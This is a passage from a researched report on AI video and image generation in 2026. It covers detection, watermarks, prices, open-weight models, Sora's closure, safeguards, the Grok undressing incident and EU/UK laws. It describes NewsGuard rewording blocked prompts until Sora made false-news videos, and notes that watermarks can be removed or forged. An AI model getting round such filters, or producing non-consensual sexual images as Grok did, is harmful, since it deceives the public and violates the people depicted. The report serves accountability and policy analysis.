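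When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector's accusations are often false. Jia and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real items. If 1% of 10,000 videos are fake, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 99, so more than half of its accusations are false. If half of the videos are fake, it correctly flags 4,500 and wrongly flags 50. It is uncertain which case is closer to reality. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, said in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* in October 2026 that half of the widely viewed content online is fake, but the share must differ greatly between, say, a celebrity gossip page and a family chat.

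### Watermarks and signed records

Some companies mark their output when they make it so that people can identify it later. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern hidden in the pixels. A signed record, usually in a format called C2PA, is attached to the file and lists the tool that made it and any later edits. Its cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has changed the record since it was signed. Runway attaches C2PA records to everything it generates, but says the standard is not infallible.

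Signed records and watermarks fail in different ways when people share a file. A signed record is detailed, but a screenshot or a conversion to another format can remove it. A watermark holds less information but may survive those steps, and it can lead a checker to a fuller record on the company's servers. It is less likely to survive if somebody runs the picture through another generator. One of the sturdier watermarks in Jia's review survived in 99.8% of pictures that a model regenerated, but in only 36.3% after a model turned the picture into a video. This drop matters because many users start a video from a still.

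Forgers can also try to plant a watermark. For one family of image generators, an audit found that a single watermarked picture could be enough to remove the mark or copy it on to something else, without access to the model or its secret keys.

| What a checker finds | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A company's watermark | That company's tool probably produced the picture or clip | What anyone changed afterwards, and who published it |
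| A valid signed record | The listed steps are as the signer declared them | Steps that nobody listed, and whether the scene is true |
| A high score from a detector | The file deserves a closer look | Which tool made it, and why |
| No mark and no record | Nothing either way | Whether it is a recording |

The last row matters most for a careful forger. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip the marking step, even where the law requires a label, and most genuine recordings have no mark either. A missing mark therefore doesn't show whether a recording is real or fabricated. A signed record from a camera is more useful for defending real footage because it can link a file to a particular device, but it can't show whether the people filmed were acting.

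## 2024 to 2026: price, hardware and open models for video

A forger can avoid a company's watermark by running an open-weight model at home, but until the middle of 2026 most viewers liked video from these models less than video from commercial ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax released H3, a model that anyone can download and that viewers rated close to the best commercial ones. Commercial video also became cheaper, and by October a ten-second clip with sound from a highly rated model could cost less than 50 cents. Access still depends on money, equipment, time and skill, and the option that requires the least of one often requires a lot of another.

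### What an arena rating means

A fair comparison of prices needs models of similar quality, and the usual measure of quality is the arena rating. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes how this testing company produces its ratings. People watch two clips that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose the one they prefer. The company then finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. If model A has the rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, A's expected share of the votes is

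$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 shared first place in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* with a rating of 1,211. The best open-weight model, Lightricks' LTX-2.3 Fast, had a rating of 976. With a 235-point gap, viewers would prefer Seedance's clip about 79% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−235/400)) ≈ 0.79, and the open-weight clip about one time in five.

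The votes measure preference, not realism, so a high rating does not mean that a model's clips would pass for recordings.

Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Arena (2026), another site that collects blind votes, put H3 at "95% of the frontier score" on 1 December, because H3 had 1,456 points and the leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, had 1,541. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change that percentage but not the predictions of how often viewers would prefer each model. The 85-point gap is more informative because it implies that viewers would prefer Google's model about 62% of the time.

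Ratings from different dates are not comparable either. LTX-2.3 Fast had 976 points in June but only 836 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* that November, although the model had not become worse. The company had replaced Seedance 1.5 Pro with Kling 3.0 Pro as the reference model, whose score it fixes at 1,000 points. Adjusting for the new reference model is not enough, because the prompts and voters had also changed. The slower LTX-2.3 Pro trailed the Fast version by 18 points in June but led it by 49 in November. Readers can safely compare two models only within the same version of the same table.

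### What a minute of video costs

In June, makers of video models charged developers between $0.30 and $30 for each minute of 1080p video with sound that the models generated.

| Model | Released | Rating, June 2026 | Price per minute | Ten-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | 1,094 | $24.00 | $4.00 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | February 2026 | 1,093 | $20.16 | $3.36 |
| Sora 2 (December version) | December 2025 | 1,080 | $6.00 | $1.00 |
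| Grok Imagine Video | January 2026 | 1,078 | $4.20 | $0.70 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | March 2026 | 1,075 | $4.80 | $0.80 |
| Sora 2 Pro | September 2025 | 1,072 | $30.00 | $5.00 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | March 2026 | 976 | $2.40 | $0.40 |
| Agnes-Video-V2.0 | May 2026 | 887 | $0.30 | $0.05 |

The cheapest model on the list had the lowest rating, but among the others, price was a poor guide to what viewers liked. Sora 2 Pro cost five times as much as the December version of Sora 2 but was rated slightly lower.

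By late October, prices varied just as widely among the best models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which rates clips that start from a picture, the top three models were within two points of one another. FLUX 3 Max cost $2.55 a minute, MiniMax H3 $4.80 and Seedance 2.5 $34.12. Part of the difference comes from resolution, because FLUX 3 Max made 720p video, which has fewer than half as many pixels as 1080p. Seedance 2.5 still cost about six times as much per pixel as FLUX 3 Max.

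Sand.ai released MAGI-2 on 25 November at 0.5 yuan a second for 1080p video, or a little over $4 a minute. 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的MAGI-2* (2026) reports that this is about a tenth of Seedance 2.5's price, and that MAGI-2 had overtaken Seedance 2.5 in Artificial Analysis's ranking of clips made from pictures. It also describes the leading closed models as so expensive that every attempt felt like burning money.

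Users pay even for the clips they throw away. The makers of the Hodgson film kept about one second in eight. At that rate, one usable ten-second clip would cost about $3.40 with FLUX 3 Max, $6.40 with H3 and $45 with Seedance 2.5. A model with a higher price per minute can still be cheaper overall if it needs fewer takes. Even $45 is very little for a fake that would once have taken an artist like Chris Umé days to make.

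### How far prices have fallen since 2024

Four models in the June table have ratings between 1,072 and 1,080, so viewers liked them about equally. The oldest, Sora 2 Pro, cost $30 a minute, and the three that followed between December and March cost $4.20 to $6, at least 80% less. Some of that difference is a premium that early buyers paid for the "Pro" version. Windows Central notes that OpenAI was already charging $1 for ten seconds of the ordinary Sora 2 in autumn 2025, which is also $6 a minute.

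Veo 3.1 is a better starting point because it was one of the best-rated models with sound when it came out. In October it still cost $24 a minute, while FLUX 3 Max was rated 110 points higher and cost about a tenth as much, though for smaller pictures. Arena's figures for 1 December put the median cost per video at $0.70 for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and $3.20 for Veo 3.1, and the ratings imply that viewers would choose the cheaper clip 73% of the time. The price of video at Veo 3.1's quality therefore fell by a factor of between four and ten during 2026.

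The price series is hard to extend to 2024 because OpenAI sold the first Sora only as part of ChatGPT subscriptions, with no price per minute, and its clips were silent. Arena ranks the original Sora 48th of 51 models. P-Video ranks above it and has a median cost of $0.32 a video, so a user can now get a clip that viewers like at least as much as Sora's for about that price. It is uncertain how far the price has fallen since 2024, because the cost of a Sora clip in December 2024 depended on how much of the subscription allowance the user used.

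Prices for a given model do not always fall. Between August and October, the listed price of Kling 3.0 Pro halved to $10.08 a minute, but that of LTX-2.3 Fast rose from $2.40 to $3.60. Resellers also add their own margin. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives a price of $0.30 a second, or $18 a minute, for Seedance 2.0 at 720p through the site Higgsfield, about twice what Artificial Analysis listed for the same resolution in August. Cheap video has become much better, but the most expensive model of October cost more than the most expensive model of June.

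### Open-weight models catch up

On 24 August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* included four generations of open-weight models. Seedance 2.0 led it with 1,191 points.

| Open-weight model | Released | Rating | How often viewers would prefer Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 Fast | October 2025 | 929 | 82% |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | March 2026 | 955 | 80% |
| MiniMax H3 | July 2026 | 1,184 | 51% |
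| LTX-2.5 Fast | August 2026 | 1,043 | 70% |

Open-weight models improved only slowly in the first half of the year. MiniMax's H3 then suddenly closed almost the whole gap, five months after Seedance 2.0 came out in China. It was also the first open-weight model with sound to overtake Sora 2 Pro, ten months after that model's release. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* reports that H3 debuted first in Artificial Analysis's test of video editing, second for clips made from text and third for clips made from images.

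The lead did not last everywhere. In October H3 was still level with the best closed models on clips made from pictures. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) describes a November ranking, also built on Artificial Analysis's votes, with an open-weight model in the top three. But in Arena's 1 December list, which uses different voters and prompts, H3 was eleventh, behind newer models such as Kling 4.0. A fair estimate of the lag is therefore a few months in late 2026, compared with most of a year at the start of 2026.

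Later open-weight releases added features and speed more than quality:

- LTX-2.5 can make several connected shots in one pass and edit real footage, according to gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.5* (2026). Its rating stayed far below H3's.
- Pika H3 Flex is a version of H3 that the company Pika trained further to work in six steps. It costs $2.10 a minute through Pika, less than half the price of H3, and viewers would still choose it over H3 about 45% of the time.
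- MAGI-2 could become the strongest open-weight model. In August Artificial Analysis labelled a preview of it as open-weight, but at the full release in November Sand.ai had only promised to publish the parameters soon. 魏 and 鲁 (2026), in *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2视频生成模型*, give its size as 480 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 480 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can handle.

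### What MiniMax published

MiniMax has put H3's parameters on Hugging Face for download, but the licence excludes many of the people who would want to use the model. Anybody in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea has to apply for a separate licence. Elsewhere, companies may use it commercially only if their revenue is below $20 million. In *Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax describes the regional limits as temporary and attributes them to unsettled regulation of generated video and its court case with Hollywood studios.

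These limits restrict companies more than individuals, and they are unlikely to deter a forger. One user replied that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading the files, and that only companies would comply. Another pointed out that the application form required a company name, which a hobbyist does not have.

MiniMax also kept two parts of the system on its own servers. One enlarges the finished clip from 768p to 2K. The other, H3-Context-IR, works out how the prompt and the reference files relate and writes detailed instructions for the model. MiniMax's model card shows the instructions for a ten-second clip of a captain on a starship. They are about 370 words long and cover the captain's hair and uniform, a cut at 4.5 seconds, the creaking of the ship and the French horn in the music. People who run H3 at home can pay to use this service, write the instructions themselves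 with MiniMax's guide, or ask a language model to write them. The work mostly takes patience with software and no longer requires the skill of a visual-effects artist.

### Running H3 on a home computer

H3 has 33 billion parameters. About 13 billion of them adjust the network at each step, and the software can calculate their effect once and leave them out of memory. Storing the other 20 billion at one byte each takes about 20 gigabytes. *MiniMax H3 開源權重*, by Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to such models, gives 21 gigabytes for the smallest version. The text network and other parts bring the minimum download to 42.5 gigabytes, compared with 123.6 at full precision.

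Few home graphics cards can hold even the smallest version. The software can get round this by offloading, which means keeping most of the network in the computer's ordinary memory and copying each part to the card when it is needed. Atlas Cloud, citing the makers of ComfyUI, a popular program for running such models, reports that a card with 12 gigabytes of memory is then enough. Stable Diffusion needed a card with about 10 gigabytes to make a single picture in 2022, so making video with sound in 2026 does not require a card with much more memory, though it takes much longer.

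The wait is long because the network compares every patch of the clip with every other. In H3 each patch covers 32 by 32 pixels and four frames. A ten-second widescreen clip at 768p therefore has about 1,000 patches in each of 60 time slices, or 60,000 in all, plus about 800 codes for the sound. The network makes about 3.7 billion comparisons each time the data pass through a layer. A five-second clip needs a quarter as many.

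Distillation shortens the wait by training a copy of the model, the student, to do in a few steps what the original, the teacher, does in many. This works because the teacher always turns the same noise into the same clip, so the student has a definite target. In one simple method, the student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, and three rounds reduce 48 steps to six.

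Guidance doubles the computation because it needs two predictions at every step. Developers can distil this too, by training the student to produce the guided prediction directly, as MiniMax did before releasing H3. A model with 48 steps and ordinary guidance would run 96 times for each clip, while a student distilled in both ways would run six times, making it 16 times faster.

Distillation affects memory use indirectly, because the network stays the same size. Software that runs the two guidance predictions side by side needs working memory for two copies of the clip, while the student needs it for only one. Distillation also makes offloading more practical, because copying 21 gigabytes to the card for each run moves 126 gigabytes over six runs, compared with about 2,000 over 96.

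The student usually loses some quality. H3 leads Pika H3 Flex by 35 points, a small gap. But on a separate table for silent clips in October, a four-step version of the open-weight model Cosmos 3 rated 22 points above the standard version. gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Flex makes 480p or 768p video at home and accepts up to 12 reference files, so a user can still supply a face and a voice.

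The time needed to generate a clip can be roughly estimated from prices. A data-centre graphics card rents for just under $2 an hour, according to the Forbes article that Windows Central quotes. MiniMax charges 80 cents for ten seconds of H3, enough to rent one such card for about 24 minutes. Pika charges 35 cents for Flex, enough for about 10 minutes. If neither company sells at a loss, the clips take no longer than this on such a card. A home card is slower, and offloading slows it further, so a clip from H3 could plausibly take an hour on a modest machine, and Flex should take well under half as long. With either model, a person could leave the computer running overnight and choose from eight or more takes in the morning, at a cost of little more than electricity.

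### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 24 March 2026 that it would withdraw its video model, Sora. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April. The service for developers closed on 24 September, and OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* states that it has no one-to-one replacement.

The Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Dataconomy (2025) put total downloads at 4.5 million by the end of October 2025. Far fewer people kept using it. The app peaked at about one million users and later fell to about 500,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* article.

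Estimates of what Sora cost differ by a factor of 15. The higher one, from Forbes, starts with a calculation by Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald. He assumed that a ten-second clip took 40 minutes of graphics-card time, which comes to about $1.30 at just under $2 an hour. Forbes then supposed that a quarter of 4.5 million users each made ten videos a day, or about 11.3 million videos in total, which would cost nearly $15 million a day. OpenAI declined to comment on the figures.

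The *Wall Street Journal*'s lower estimate, about $1 million a day, fits the number of users better. At $1.30 each, that pays for about 770,000 clips, or roughly one a day for each user at the peak. For the Forbes figure to be right, more than a million people would have to make ten clips every day, and the *Journal* counted fewer users than that. Neither figure comes from OpenAI's accounts.

Even at the lower estimate, the app's total in-app purchases would have covered less than two days of costs. *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?*, by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts those purchases at $1.4 million. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, wrote in October 2025 that the economics were "currently completely unsustainable", according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. Developers paid $1 for a ten-second clip, less than Mathivanan's estimate of its cost, so OpenAI may have lost money on those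 sales too.

OpenAI said the closure was about priorities. Axios reported that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power at a time when all the leading AI companies were short of processors. The *Journal* added that OpenAI moved that capacity to coding and business products because of competition from Anthropic, and that it had problems with copyright and worried about its brand. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models. The closure ended a deal in which Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion, though no money had changed hands.

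So low prices were probably only part of the reason. Sora competed for chips with products that earned more from them, and could have lost out even if it had covered its costs. The closure shows that access to a hosted model depends on what else its owner could do with the hardware. People who had built their work around Sora had a month to leave the app and six months to leave the developer service, but they could not keep the model.

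It did not reduce what the public as a whole could make. By December, Arena listed 13 models above Sora 2 Pro, including several that cost less than a dollar a video, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI meant to bring its own model back. Some of those cheap services may be selling below cost, so they could raise their prices or close. Pika's low price for a model based on H3 is less likely to disappear. If Pika stopped offering the model, another company could rent graphics cards and run the same files, subject to the licence, and people who had already downloaded them could keep using them.

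## 2025 and 2026: refusals, likeness rules and law

When OpenAI closed Sora, all its users lost access to the model. More often, a company keeps its model available but blocks particular requests, and governments have begun to require some of this blocking. Millière's forecast could therefore fail the test of access, however good the models become. The counterargument is that restrictions affect only people who use restricted tools, since anyone can download an open-weight model and many websites accept requests that the large companies block.

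### Where a service can block a request

A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop a fabrication at several points:

1. Before the user types anything, it can ask for payment, proof of age or proof of identity, or block whole countries.
2. It can check the words of the prompt.
3. It can check uploaded photos, clips and recordings for real people or copyrighted characters.
4. It can ask for evidence that the person shown has agreed, as Sora did when users recorded themselves for a cameo.
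5. It can check the finished picture or clip before the user sees it.
6. It can trace a clip back to an account afterwards and close the account.

Checking uploads is the main protection for a neighbour or a classmate, because a generator needs a photo or a clip to reproduce their face. It does less for a film star, whose face a generator may be able to produce from the name alone, so protecting the star also requires checking the prompt or the finished clip.

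In CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing app, Seedance 2.0 rejects uploaded pictures that contain real faces or copyrighted characters. Six Hollywood studios had complained to ByteDance after the clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting. But *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that other companies also sell access to Seedance 2.0, and that it is unclear whether the safeguards apply there.

Filters cannot reliably detect intent to deceive from a prompt or image, because those for a fake bribe can be identical to those for a scene in a crime drama. They instead check for features that often accompany harm, such as real faces, nudity or violence, which blocks some honest users and lets some forgers through.

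### NewsGuard's test of Sora 2

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Sora 2 came out, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested how often the model would make a video of a false claim (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). They took the 20 newest claims in NewsGuard's database, skipping six about named officials because OpenAI's rules already barred videos of public figures. They turned each claim into a short prompt and, if Sora blocked it, reworded it up to twice.

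Sora made a video for 16 of the 20 claims (80%), 11 at the first attempt and five after rewording. Each video usually took less than five minutes. With only 20 claims, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. The four it blocked were two medical claims, one about the National Guard and protesters, and one that blamed Israel for an attack on a British synagogue. NewsGuard could not determine why Sora blocked only these.

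Most of the videos were imitation news broadcasts in which an anchor read the claim. These are weaker fabrications than footage of the event, because viewers still have to trust the anchor and can check whether the broadcaster ran the story. The 80% figure therefore measures how often Sora's filters let a false claim through, not how often the videos would fool viewers. NewsGuard noticed mismatched lips and abrupt changes between frames in some of the videos. Still, three Sora videos supposedly showing police pepper-spraying protesters had drawn millions of views that month, despite Sora's visible watermark.

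The block on public figures worked better. Sora rejected prompts that named the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. One request on 10 October still produced somebody who looked like him, but the same request failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October. Attempts to depict Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness within days, which a company can do only while it runs the model itself.

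RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025), an Australian university newsletter, reports a harsher judgment from misinformation researchers who had made videos of bomb scares and mass shootings with Sora despite OpenAI's ban on promoting violence. They called its safeguards effectively "not real". That goes too far, given the blocks on public figures and the four claims that NewsGuard could not illustrate, but the safeguards did not stop someone willing to try three times.

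Sora has since closed, so NewsGuard's figure is a poor guide to what Kling or Seedance would block in December 2026. But Luo and colleagues had a similar experience earlier that year. Despite frequent refusals, they got a clip for every one of their news stories.

### Tools that undress people in photos

Nearly all large AI companies forbid sexual images of real people, so these images are a better test of whether restrictions can keep a capability from the public. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an audit in which the European watchdog AI Forensics tested nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face. Seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a share that must come from a larger group than these nine.

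Nudifiers are websites that specialise in turning pictures of people into nude images. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) and Benjamin Shultz audited ten of the most popular. They used a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist, to avoid harming anybody. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight started work without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The main safeguard was a box or pop-up in which users confirmed that they had consent.

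The person in the test picture was not real, so the audit could not show whether any site would have recognised that a real person had not agreed. A ticked box cannot show whether the person pictured agreed. Visitors need only a photo and a browser, so the software does not have to be easy to run at home. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that such services ask only for an email address and provide the first few images free.

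Open-weight models are part of the reason these sites exist. At least two of the ten sites sent photos to a model they labelled as one of Alibaba's open-weight models, which Alibaba cannot withdraw.

### Grok, December 2025 and January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, offered image editing to a mass audience with weak safeguards. Users of Musk's social network, X, could ask Grok's account there to alter a photo that somebody had posted. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), users flooded it from late December with requests to undress women and children in real photos, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results in public.

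Three groups estimated how many sexualised images it posted.

| Who counted | Period | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, deepfake researcher | 24 hours in early January | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | nine days | at least 1.8 million, of women only | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 11 days from 29 December | 3.0 million | 11,400 |

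Oh's hourly rate appears in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), and the other figures follow from the published totals. The rates differ partly because the groups counted different things over different periods. The *Times* counted only images of women and aimed to be conservative. A reprint of its article, *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, says journalists ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok had posted between 1 and 7 January. One model picked out images of women, the other judged whether they were sexual, and the journalists then checked a selection by hand.

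The CCDH, a British nonprofit, used AI to help analyse a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made over eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised. The CCDH applied that share to all 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, which gave an estimate of about 3 million. Chance alone would change that total by only about 1%, but the definition of "sexualised" affects it much more. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions, so the 3 million includes many images that were not nudes.

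The CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children, or one every 41 seconds. This estimate is based on roughly 100 images, about 0.5% of the sample, so sampling error alone could put the real number between about 18,000 and 28,000.

None of these totals is a count of images made without consent. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed, and some users were probably editing pictures of themselves. The best evidence on consent is a sample of about 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian. The posts are not a random sample of Grok's images, so the share among all its images may differ. If half of the CCDH's estimated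 3 million were non-consensual, users made 1.5 million such images in 11 days.

Each image took a photo and a sentence or so of ordinary language. Users did not need to install software or learn a skill, and the tool was free until X began charging. On the loose reading of Millière's forecast, which allows a reference photo, this is the clearest case so far of the general public altering pictures of real people by describing the change. The kind of change was narrow, and users left nearly all the detail to the model.

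On 14 January, X limited image tools to paying users, blocked the feature in places where it was illegal, added technical barriers and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify, but it does not show that the person in the photo has agreed.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok. In the United States, the tool kept running with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (19 January 2026). The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create.

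All three counts end before 14 January, so they don't measure how far output fell after X restricted the feature. About a week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app still produced undressed images of real people. In *Sexualized images on X*, a piece for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh writes that the problem on X went much further than Grok and that X had blocked the group's attempts to study it.

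### Laws on making, not only sharing

Laws against intimate fakes have mostly punished people for sharing them. Some of the newer rules also cover making them, or supplying the tool.

| Place | What the rule covers | In force | Covers making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Supplying or using AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
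| European Union | Marking generated media in a form that software can read | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Yes, but it forbids no content |
| United States (Take It Down Act) | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones; platforms must remove them within 48 hours | May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 | No |
| United Kingdom | Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking somebody to create one | Early 2026 | Yes |
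| China | Labelling generated media, both visibly and in the file's data | September 2025 | Yes, but it forbids no content |

Britain therefore treats the person who types the request as an offender even if nobody else sees the picture. American federal law applies once somebody publishes the picture or threatens to. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain now has a 48-hour removal rule too, while the EU still sets platforms no fixed deadline.

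The Chinese rules matter beyond China because ByteDance, Kuaishou and MiniMax are all based there. The rules let a provider leave off the visible label at a user's request if it keeps a record, for at least six months, of who received the file. The record makes the user easier to trace but doesn't help viewers recognize the file as AI-generated.

The EU's ban is the most ambitious of these rules because it targets the tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both introduced one in March 2026, two months after the Grok images.

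Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text. It covers realistic pictures, video or sound showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has explicitly consented. A supplier breaks the rule in either of two cases:

- Making such material is the purpose of the system.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the supplier has not built in reasonable safeguards.

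An organisation that merely uses a system breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make such material.

The second case covers more than nudifiers. A general image editor that undresses people on request could fall under the ban even if its maker did not intend that use. It is less clear how the ban applies to open-weight models. A model's maker could argue that users have to modify it significantly before it can do this, but a website that offers a modified model ready to use is itself a supplier.

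Many of the Grok images might still be legal under the ban. The CCDH counted images of people in swimwear and underwear, but the ban concerns intimate parts and explicit activities, and exempts edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts. Much will depend on how regulators interpret those words. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The ban also leaves out most of what Millière's forecast covers. It does not stop a person from generating a fake confession, explosion or bribe. For these, the AI Act relies on marking, but a forger with an open-weight model can skip it, and the marks only have to be as robust as is technically feasible.

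The ban also does not apply to everyone who makes an intimate image, because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer", the user of a system, excludes people who use it for purely personal purposes. Whether they can be punished for making such an image therefore depends on national criminal law.

### What enforcement has shown

Mantzarlis and Shultz found that nine of the ten most visited nudifiers were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December 2026, when the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only site that seemed to be down was one under Estonian law. It cites an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation with the same figures, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

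Most of the sites had not closed or blocked European visitors before the deadline, although the text had been public since July. One day is too short to judge a law, and fines take time, but some sites will not fear a fine if they have no assets in Europe. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudifier with sales of €2 million a year would therefore face at most €140,000.

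The ban also does little for people outside the EU. The digital rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that EU companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. It also objects that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong procedure.

Small sites abroad have been the weak point for some time. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for such material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They describe 50 members, 46 of them women (about one in six of the women), as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. This figure includes traces in search results and pages that pair a politician's portrait with a link to a nudifier. The sites hosted manipulated images of eight members, all of them women, or roughly one woman in 35. Even the lower number is high for one workplace. Shultz and colleagues blame rules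 that apply only after the harm, rely on victims to report it, and place the strictest duties on the largest platforms.

Regulators have begun to put pressure on the companies that lead people to these sites. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had requested information from Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta. Mantzarlis and Shultz had found that the nudifiers still depended on services from Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta. If these companies cut the sites off, many casual users would probably give up, but people who already know how to run a model themselves would be unaffected.

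The Grok investigation was a simpler case for enforcement, because X is a known company with a European business and the Digital Services Act already applied to it. By 3 December 2026, nearly a year after the images appeared, the Commission still had not announced an outcome. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Europe should enforce the laws it has before adding more. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

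Vergnolle's argument is strongest for the large platforms, where a regulator can demand documents and collect a fine. It is weaker for a nudifier with no European office, which the Digital Services Act's strictest duties never covered. Under the new ban, the Commission's AI Office would handle a fresh complaint about Grok, rather than national authorities. Cuatrecasas explains that this office alone supervises AI systems built into very large platforms.
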